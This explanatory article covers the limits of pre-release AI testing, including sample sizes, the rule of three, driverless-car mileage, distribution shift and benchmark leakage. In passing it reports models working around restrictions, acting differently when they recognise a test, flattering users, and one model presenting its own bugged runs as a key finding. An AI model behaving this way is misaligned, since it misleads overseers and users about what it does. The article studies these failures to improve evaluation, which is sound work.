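# Rare AI failures that escape testing before release, and what beta tests can and cannot reveal

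## How AI systems are tested before release, and how failures get through

Before releasing an AI system, developers test it to learn how it will behave in public use. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, testing includes exams with known answers, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, trial use by employees and customers, and a gradual release during which engineers watch for trouble. Other machine-learning products, from spam filters to driverless cars, are tested in similar ways. Some serious faults still appear only in deployment, when real users give the system real tasks. Many of these failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably not reveal them, though a product with hundreds of millions of users may produce them every day.

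### The usual sequence of tests

Developers follow broadly the same testing process, though they vary the order and skip steps for smaller updates. One of the fullest public accounts of it is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered its users.

Developers usually start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They use them to compare systems, for example to check whether a new version solves more maths problems than the old one and whether it has got worse at anything. OpenAI runs benchmarks for maths, coding, chat and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check".

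Safety tests check more narrowly whether the system will do particular harmful things, such as help with a weapon or answer a suicidal person badly. A developer may require a system to pass them before release. In spring 2025, the tests OpenAI required dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also measured deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but mainly to track progress, and a poor result did not directly stop a launch. It has since committed to letting such behaviour block a release.

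Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. It shows what a determined or inventive person could get the system to do, and developers can turn the findings into permanent tests. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes checking the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. Chowdhury and Kumar argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that red-teaming suits the early stage, when developers are still finding out how a system fails, and that benchmarks suit a later stage, once they know what to measure.

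Employees then use the new version in their own work, which shows what goes wrong in ordinary tasks while the developer can still watch closely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that monitoring of the company's internal traffic found the model working around restrictions to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored. Internal use has its own risks, and OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff may use it. The test checks whether the model acts as its developers and users intend.

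In a beta test, a limited group of outside users works with the system before general release, and the developer learns about uses its staff didn't think to try. In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to randomly chosen users, keeps the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

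The term "beta" goes back to IBM. By the 1950s, its engineers called the check of a product before its public announcement the "A" test and the check before manufacture the "B" test. IBM dropped the labels during the 1960s, but other companies had noticed them by then. In later software practice, alpha meant testing inside the company and beta meant testing by outsiders, which IBM called a field test. Companies still use the terms loosely. Google kept the beta label on Gmail until 2009, long after the service was in wide use, and the "alpha" phase that OpenAI proposed in 2025 was for volunteers among its users, which would make it a beta test in the older sense.

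General release often happens in steps too. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the system to a growing share of users and decides at each step whether to continue, pause or reverse. The first small share is called the canary group, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. Each step tests whether anything breaks that did not break with fewer users. If something does, the developer can return to the previous version, which is called a rollback. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations first, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

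After release, developers rely on automatic checks, user reports and studies of real use to monitor what the system does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this monitoring crucial because AI systems' behaviour varies and surprises the people who run them.

Different testing steps can give conflicting results for the same product. NIST built a testing programme with three levels: pre-written prompts to confirm what a product can do, red-teaming to provoke failures, and field testing to see the effects of regular use. In a pilot, NIST (2025) scored products out of 10 for the risk of invalid or unreliable output, with higher scores being worse. A travel planner did best on the pre-written prompts, scoring 0.72, compared with 2.88 under red-teaming and 2.36 in field testing. A meal planner did worst on the pre-written prompts, scoring 6.30, compared with 3.39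 and 2.80. The prompt sets were tiny, with five questions for the travel planner and eight for the meal planner, so the scores themselves are weak evidence, and the differences between methods are more interesting.

### Why learned systems are harder to test

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit rules, and a tester can compare its output with a specification. In machine learning, developers instead adjust millions or billions of numbers until the system's outputs on training examples look right, and nobody writes the resulting rules.

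A language model may give two different answers to the same request, partly because developers have it pick each next word with some randomness. They can reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but some variation remains because changes in server load cause small rounding differences. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in agents, which are models that take actions such as browsing the web or issuing refunds. They gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, at temperature zero where the models allowed it. They scored each task by (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, including recent ones, so one pass on a task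 is weak evidence that the next attempt will pass. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction, though most coped well when the software tools around them broke.

It is also impossible to specify the right response to everything a person might type. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged flattery at a time when no release test checked for it. Even narrow rules leave doubtful cases for the grader, the person or model that decides whether an output is a failure. The rules in the NIST pilot were as simple as keeping TV plots secret or respecting a nut allergy, but annotators deciding whether a product had broken them still answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgements, about 15%.

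Testers also cannot check only the part of a language model that changed, because largely the same numbers produce its poems, its tax advice and its computer code. On a website, by contrast, an engineer who alters the billing page has some reason to think the login page still works. OpenAI tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Its early assessment of the flattering update was that adjustments that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem when combined. Even a small change therefore requires running the full set of tests again.

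### Failure rate, exposure and severity

The failure rate is the share of uses (conversations, requests, miles driven) in which a defined failure occurs. Exposure is the number of uses a system gets in a given period, in testing or in deployment. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of failures. Suppose an assistant recommends a dangerous drug dose once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of showing at least one case. After release, at the same failure rate, 100 million conversations a week will produce about 100 cases a week.

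Severity is how much harm one failure causes. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

An average benchmark score contains almost no information about a failure that is both rare and severe. For example, the old version of an agent might succeed on 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks and the new version on 920, a gain of two points, even though the new version also wipes a customer's files once in 50,000 tasks. There is only about a 2% chance that the file-wiping would happen during the benchmark, and if it did, it would lower the score by a tenth of a point, the same as failing a task by misspelling a name.

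Rabanser and colleagues try to account for severity in their safety score. The score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the average breach is, on a scale where a minor breach counts 0.25 and a grave one counts 1. This is better than a plain average, but it can give frequent minor breaches the same score as rare grave ones. An agent that commits minor breaches in 4% of tasks and an agent that commits grave ones in 1% both score 0.99. The researchers also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other qualities would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

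Aviation regulators attach explicit probabilities to levels of severity. The same researchers cite the US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. AI testers are a long way from setting targets like this. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written by Keller, Steed and Bergman for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still lists as open questions how to tell worst-case performance from average reliability and how well tests before deployment predict what happens afterwards.

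### Five ways a failure gets through

A failure can go undetected through every step before release for one or more of five reasons. The short cases illustrating them are invented.

A test may have too few trials to reveal a rare failure. If a travel assistant cancels the wrong booking once in 200,000 requests, testers who make 5,000 requests will probably miss it. Even a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 automated sessions in which another model probed its behaviour in simulated scenarios. Some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of sessions, which the company regards as an inherent limit of such testing.

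Test inputs may differ from those in real use, a mismatch known as distribution shift. For example, a health chatbot might pass tests that use tidy questions written by doctors, then receive questions from panicked parents who mix two languages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) identifies two separate problems. Test suites can cover too few kinds of use, and testers often choose prompts because they are likely to cause trouble, which distorts estimates of how often trouble will occur. Anthropic lists gaps in coverage in its own audit, where most sessions are in English and few are very long or involve several AI agents working together.

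The system that ships sometimes differs from the one that was tested in its settings, servers or surrounding software. For example, a team might test a model with web search off and release the product with it on. Anthropic's alignment tests focus on the model itself and much less on products such as the Claude app. Testers may also not know which configuration they have tested. Gray Swan, which tests Claude models for Anthropic, found that a changed default setting had switched on thinking (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) in runs it had labelled "without thinking". Williams and colleagues forecast a new model's failures by replaying past conversations with it, and they traced most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the test and live environments. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

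A failure may get through because no test measures it. For example, a tutoring app could score well for correct answers while discouraging weaker pupils from trying, if nobody has written a test for discouragement. Repeating the existing tests would not help, because the app would pass every time. This is how OpenAI came to release an update that flattered users. No release test tracked flattery, and the A/B test showed that users liked the new version.

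A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. For example, an office agent might ask permission before deleting files in a folder named "sandbox_test" but not in a customer's folder. Some current models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert review.

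A test can find no failures even when all five of these problems are present, so a clean result does not show that the system is safe. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added the caveat that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Running more trials helps when there were too few, but if the prompts are unrepresentative or the settings are wrong, more trials only give a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate.

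## How many trials a tolerable failure rate requires

Before testing whether a failure is rare enough, a developer has to decide what failure rate is tolerable. That rate sets a minimum number of trials, which for serious failures is often far more than an ordinary test includes. A real test usually needs even more, because the minimum assumes that the test has no other flaws.

### From a tolerable number of failures to a rate

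Take again the assistant that sometimes recommends a dangerous drug dose. Suppose its developer expects a billion conversations in the first ten weeks and could accept 1,000 dangerous answers in that time, because pharmacists would catch almost all of them. Dividing 1,000 by a billion gives a tolerable failure rate of one in a million. If the developer could accept only ten, the tolerable rate would be one in 100 million.

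Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is a limit of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought it reasonable, though it sounds very strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems that add their own risk.

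Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign, which a neural network detects in camera images. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because pilots also look out for signs themselves. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once per 1,000 flight hours. After engineers divide that allowance among the system's parts and adjust it for the number of signs on a typical flight, the learned component may fail once in 5,000 flights.

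### The rule of three

Suppose each conversation has the same chance *p* of producing a dangerous dose, regardless of what happens in the others. One conversation passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* conversations all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million and *n* at 10,000, the chance that all pass is 99%, which leaves the 1% chance of seeing a failure in the earlier example.

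When a test finds no failures, testers usually rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million clean conversations.

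| Clean conversations | Chance that a test this size would have shown a one-in-a-million failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

If the test shows one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, the failure rate at which a test would show at most one failure only 5% of the time. If *m* is the expected number of failures, *n* × *p*, the chance of seeing at most one is close to e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*), which equals 0.05 when *m* is about 4.74. A plan that allows for one failure needs about 4.7 million conversations to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, and a plan that allows for two needs about 6.3 million.

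The tester has to choose the plan in advance. Someone who plans 3 million trials, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4.7 million gives a bad system a second chance to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would pass this test about 7.6% of the time, instead of the 5% under the original plan.

A system that meets the target can also fail the test. If the assistant's true failure rate is one in 2 million, half the target rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million conversations without a failure. At one in 10 million, the chance is 74%. To be likely to pass, a developer needs either a system much better than its target or a much longer test.

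### What breaks the calculation

Three million conversations count as 3 million trials only if they are independent. Testers often build large test sets by rewording a smaller number of prompts. Suppose they write 100 versions of each of 30,000 prompts, and all the versions of a prompt pass or fail together. The test then contains only 30,000 independent trials, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above one in 10,000. Rewording does change some models' answers, so such a test is equivalent to somewhere between 30,000 and 3 million independent trials. Repeating identical prompts can add even less because, as Pai points out, a fixed model with no randomness gives the same answer every time.

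Graders miss failures too. If a grader detects 80% of dangerous doses, the tester needs 3.75 million clean conversations instead of 3 million, and at 50%, 6 million. This correction works only if the misses are random. If the grader makes the same mistake as the assistant about a particular drug, it will approve that answer every time, and more trials won't reveal the failure. People could grade the conversations instead, but at a minute each, one person would need about 25 working years to read 3 million.

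A clean test result applies only to the version tested. If a developer finds a dangerous answer after 2 million conversations and retrains the model to remove it, the developer can't run another million and claim 3 million clean conversations, because the retraining may have created a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that most statistical models of debugging assumed fixes worked. They thought the only way to gain confidence in a fix was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

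The failure rate also depends on what people ask. Pai defines a model's probability of failure as the total probability, in use, of all the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose the assistant recommends a dangerous dose in answer to one of every 100 questions about premature babies, and such questions make up one in 10,000 real conversations. Its failure rate is one in a million. If these questions are ten times rarer in the test set, the failure rate in testing is one in 10 million, and 3 million trials will probably show no failures. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same difficulty with ordinary software. The same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

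### Why testing alone cannot establish ultra-high reliability

In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long such tests would take for systems like flight controls. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

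Fixing bugs and projecting the improvement forward may not get engineers to the target much faster, because frequent bugs show up early and the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli made such a projection with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after one fix to under 0.1% after six. If the trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

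Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. There were far more shared failures than there would be if failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

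Testing cannot show that highly reliable versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagined two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if joint failures were a thousand times as frequent, a tester who ran the system for 100 years would probably see none. AI developers face the same problem when they use one language model to check another, especially if the two models learned from similar data.

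Littlewood and Strigini instead calculated what an observer should believe after watching a system work. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, then after 1,000 hours without a failure there is a 50:50 chance of another 1,000 hours without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must already have watched a billion such hours. The same starting assumption reproduces the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the assumption was unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, so they also calculated how much an observer would need to know. In their example, an observer who saw 1,000 hours without a failure could conclude that the system had an even chance of running a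 million hours without one only if they had put that chance at about 46% before the test.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Aviation guidelines avoid failure probabilities for software and require a more rigorous development process as the consequences of failure get worse. Pai still expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components.

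One advantage of testing language models over flight controls is that a developer can run many conversations at once, much faster than users would have them, so 3 million trials is feasible. Butler and Finelli found a similar exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their million-year test would shrink to 1.3 years. For the assistant, a target of one failure in a million conversations is feasible if the developer can find enough realistic questions and grade the answers. A target of one in 100 million would take 300 million conversations without a failure.

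### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial and a death as a failure. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The number of death-free miles needed to show a rate no higher than that is ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a death. At 95% confidence, this is the rule of three again, and 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

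The required test mileage is lowest for cars that never kill anybody. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 20% safer than people, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it at 95% confidence, which would take a hundred-car fleet around 500 years. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

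The arithmetic is right, but the number of years depends on the size of the fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A company can reach that scale only by putting its cars into ordinary use, so it would gather much of the evidence after release.

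Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million at the end of March, according to an earlier version of its figures. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July.

RAND's test allows no deaths, so passing that total is not enough to complete it. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Waymo includes fatal crashes in broader categories and says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone. It also pools miles from many software releases. Even without a death, the 51 million miles driven between April and June would rule out only rates above 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times RAND's figure for human drivers.

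The evidence on more frequent kinds of crash is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Even the 95% confidence upper bound for three crashes, about 0.03 per million miles, is far below the human figure of 0.21. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

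These rates apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that a fair comparison of crashes per mile must also account for location, road type and operating conditions. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within each city, but its comparison covers only surface streets, in places with little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly cautioned that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads.

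Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. That meant fewer people on board to hurt. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbag-deployment crashes, which don't depend on having a passenger, fell by a similar amount. According to IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate rates for other companies.

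Alarming headlines can rest on very few incidents. The newsletter Changing Lanes examined a report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans, which put Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. One incident made up a third of the report's case. If that means three incidents in all, the usual 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, so Waymo could be much safer or much more dangerous than those drivers.

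### How far earlier evidence can replace trials

Critics of RAND's method object that it leaves out everything known about a car before it starts driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues argued that nobody would put an autonomous car on the road without good reason to trust it, and preferred to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

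A Bayesian calculation can answer this, but its result depends on the beliefs that go into it. Conservative Bayesian methods limit wishful thinking by having the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose the assistant's developer is 90% sure, before testing, that its failure rate is no higher than one in 100 million. A conservative assessor would assign the remaining 10% probability to a rate just above the target of one in a million, because testing is least likely to catch a bad system that narrowly misses the target.

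The odds that the assistant meets its target start at 9 to 1. A clean run of a million conversations is about 2.7 times as likely from the good system as from the bad one, so it multiplies the odds by 2.7. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 750,000 clean conversations, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. A developer that starts only 50% sure needs about 3 million, the same as under the rule of three. A clean test of 10,000 conversations would barely change the developer's confidence in either case, raising 90% to only 90.1%.

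The saving therefore depends on whether the developer has good grounds for the 90%, and one source is its record. Under a formula Littlewood and Strigini use, an observer who starts with no view and sees all of ten releases succeed should put the chance of another success at 11 in 12, or 92%. For an AI product, success would mean that each earlier model had met the target in use, which a developer might know after billions of conversations. The new model must also resemble the old ones in whatever made them safe, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software. Keeping the changes small offers limited reassurance too, as OpenAI found when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

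Knowing a system's structure can help when engineers can inspect the parts and work out how they interact. They can't do this in the same way for a model whose rules nobody wrote, but they can put ordinary software around it. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 conversations, and a separate program that checks every dose against a table of safe limits misses one dangerous dose in 100. Together they would let through one dangerous dose per million conversations. Testing the two parts separately seems to take few trials. By the rule of three, the model would need 30,000 conversations without a dangerous dose, and the checker would need to catch all of 300 dangerous doses.

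This smaller test works only if the 300 doses resemble the model's real errors. If testers invent the doses, the checker may do well on obvious overdoses but miss the subtle errors that the model makes. Collecting 300 of the model's own errors, at one in 10,000 conversations, takes about 3 million conversations, as many as testing the whole system directly.

Designers can also build the system so that its learned part doesn't need to be as reliable. In Pai's example, the pilot remains the main protection against missing a sign, so the neural network can fail as often as once in 5,000 flights. About 15,000 failure-free trial flights would support that limit. Britain's nuclear regulator took a similar approach to conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini cite its guideline that plant designers should never assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however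 good it seems, and should rely on separate safety mechanisms for any reliability beyond that.

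## Why a benchmark score does not carry over to real use

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate in real use only if the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. Benchmark questions often don't. Benchmark developers write one set for everybody, favour tasks that a computer can mark, and often publish the questions, so later models may train on them.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and in real use. They warn that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful a system will be in practice. They cite a study in which an agent wrote working code, but people had to spend considerable effort documenting, formatting and tidying it before a real project could use it. Companies in many industries build on the same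 few models, which makes it very hard to test a model for everything people will do with it.

The size of the gap between a benchmark score and performance in real use depends on both the benchmark and the deployment. Suppose a city council plans to use an assistant to answer residents' questions about housing benefit, and the supplier reports a score of 99% on a benchmark of 1,000 benefit questions. Residents could still get much worse results, for several reasons.

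### Distribution shift

A benchmark's failure rate is a weighted average. If a share *pᵢ* of the test questions is of type *i*, and the model fails on a fraction *fᵢ* of that type, the failure rate is the sum of *pᵢfᵢ* over all types. In use, the types occur in different shares *qᵢ*, and the failure rate becomes the sum of *qᵢfᵢ*.

Suppose the council's assistant fails on 0.5% of complete questions and on 5.5% of questions that leave out something important, such as whether the resident lives with a partner. If 10% of the benchmark questions are incomplete, the failure rate is 1%, which gives the score of 99%. If 60% of residents' questions are incomplete, the same model fails on 3.5% of questions in use.

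Statisticians call this covariate shift. A council that knows its mix of questions can correct for it by reweighting the benchmark results, but only for types of question that the benchmark contains. If the benchmark has no questions about parents who share custody, reweighting cannot show how the assistant handles those questions.

The right answers can change too. If the government raises benefit rates in April, an assistant that matched a March answer key will start giving wrong figures, even if residents ask the same questions. Small differences in presentation can also cause failures. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant details in a maths problem made models much less accurate and a pop-up advert on a website derailed an agent's whole task.

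A well-known medical example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

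Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. That proportion depends partly on how common sepsis is, and patients developed it in about 7% of the Michigan stays. In a hospital where they developed it in 2% of stays, a model with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be right in about one flagged stay in 26.

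Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. The researchers and Epic had also defined sepsis differently, so testing on different patients may explain only part of the drop. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records before using it. That advice implies that a score from one group of hospitals may not hold at another.

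### Averages that hide a failing group

Suppose that 1% of the council's residents write in Somali and the rest in English, and that a benchmark of 1,000 questions has the same proportions. The assistant correctly answers six of the ten Somali questions and 984 of the 990 English ones. Its overall score is 99%, but it scores 99.4% in English and 60% in Somali. If the council receives 100,000 questions a month in the same proportions, Somali speakers will get 400 of the 1,000 wrong answers, or 40%, although they are only 1% of users.

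The supplier has little reason to notice, because fixing every error in Somali would raise the score only from 99% to 99.4%, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.6 points on 1,000 questions. A separate score for Somali would be unreliable with only ten questions, because an assistant that is right 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight of them right. Measuring accuracy in Somali to within five points takes about 370 questions. The supplier could write these specially, since a random sample would need about 37,000 residents' questions to include that many in Somali.

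Real gaps between groups can be larger than in this example. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of questions about everyday life in Ethiopia. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. Bengio and colleagues also note that benchmarks are heavily skewed towards English, so an average score across them would do little to reveal the gap.

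The system may fail for a group of users that nobody thought to label, such as people with two part-time jobs or people who photograph a letter from the council instead of typing out their question. A reviewer can sometimes find such a group by reading the failures and looking for what they have in common, but only if the supplier provides the individual answers as well as the score.

### Test questions the model has already seen

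When benchmark questions end up in a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers. Researchers call this leakage or contamination. Suppose 800 of the council's 1,000 benchmark questions had leaked, and the assistant answered all 800 correctly but only 190 of the other 200. It would score 99%, but its accuracy on new questions would be about 95%, with five times as many failures. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track nor disclose whether leakage has happened.

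The best way to measure leakage is to write new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular set of school maths problems in style and difficulty. The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new set, while many of the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Leakage therefore distorts comparisons between models as well as individual scores.

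Information can also leak into the inputs of a test. The sepsis model drew on hospital records, which contain traces of what doctors already suspect, such as an order for a blood test. A high risk score after such an order adds little to what the doctor already knows. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, for the subset of those predictions made before doctors had recognised the problem, when they most needed a warning.

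### Tasks chosen because they are easy to score

Developers want benchmarks they can run often without paying people to mark the answers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this restricts benchmarks to tidy tasks with clear answers. Its example is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI remained small.

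The example is not a perfect fit, because human experts did much of GDPval's grading, and companies may simply be slow to adopt a tool that works. But GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas a real employee often has to work out what the client wants and find the files first.

Results from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects such as architectural drawings and video animation, suggest that this difference matters. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. GPT-5.5 is a later model than the one that matched experts on GDPval.

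Tests give different results partly because they count partial success differently. Suppose a job has ten requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. A benchmark that awards marks for each requirement will give the model an average score of 90%, but a client who needs all ten will accept its work about 35% of the time.

Epoch, a research group that studies AI progress, graded models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements the group would set for a human, and that all of their work would have needed revision or been unusable. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark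 that checked only whether the code ran could have marked that experiment as a success.

The 65% does not measure how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually complete it in one try, and removing tasks that models have mastered lowers the average. The graders also judged the work by their own organisation's standards, which another employer might not share.

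### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can get the same benchmark score in different ways. Suppose a benchmark tests benefit calculations, and every question from a resident who lives with a partner contains the word "partner". One model works out who lives in the household, while another just looks for that word, and both get the same score. If a resident then writes that her boyfriend has moved in, only the first model calculates her benefit correctly.

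Many different models can fit the same training data and score about equally well on the same test, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on some artificially degraded images.

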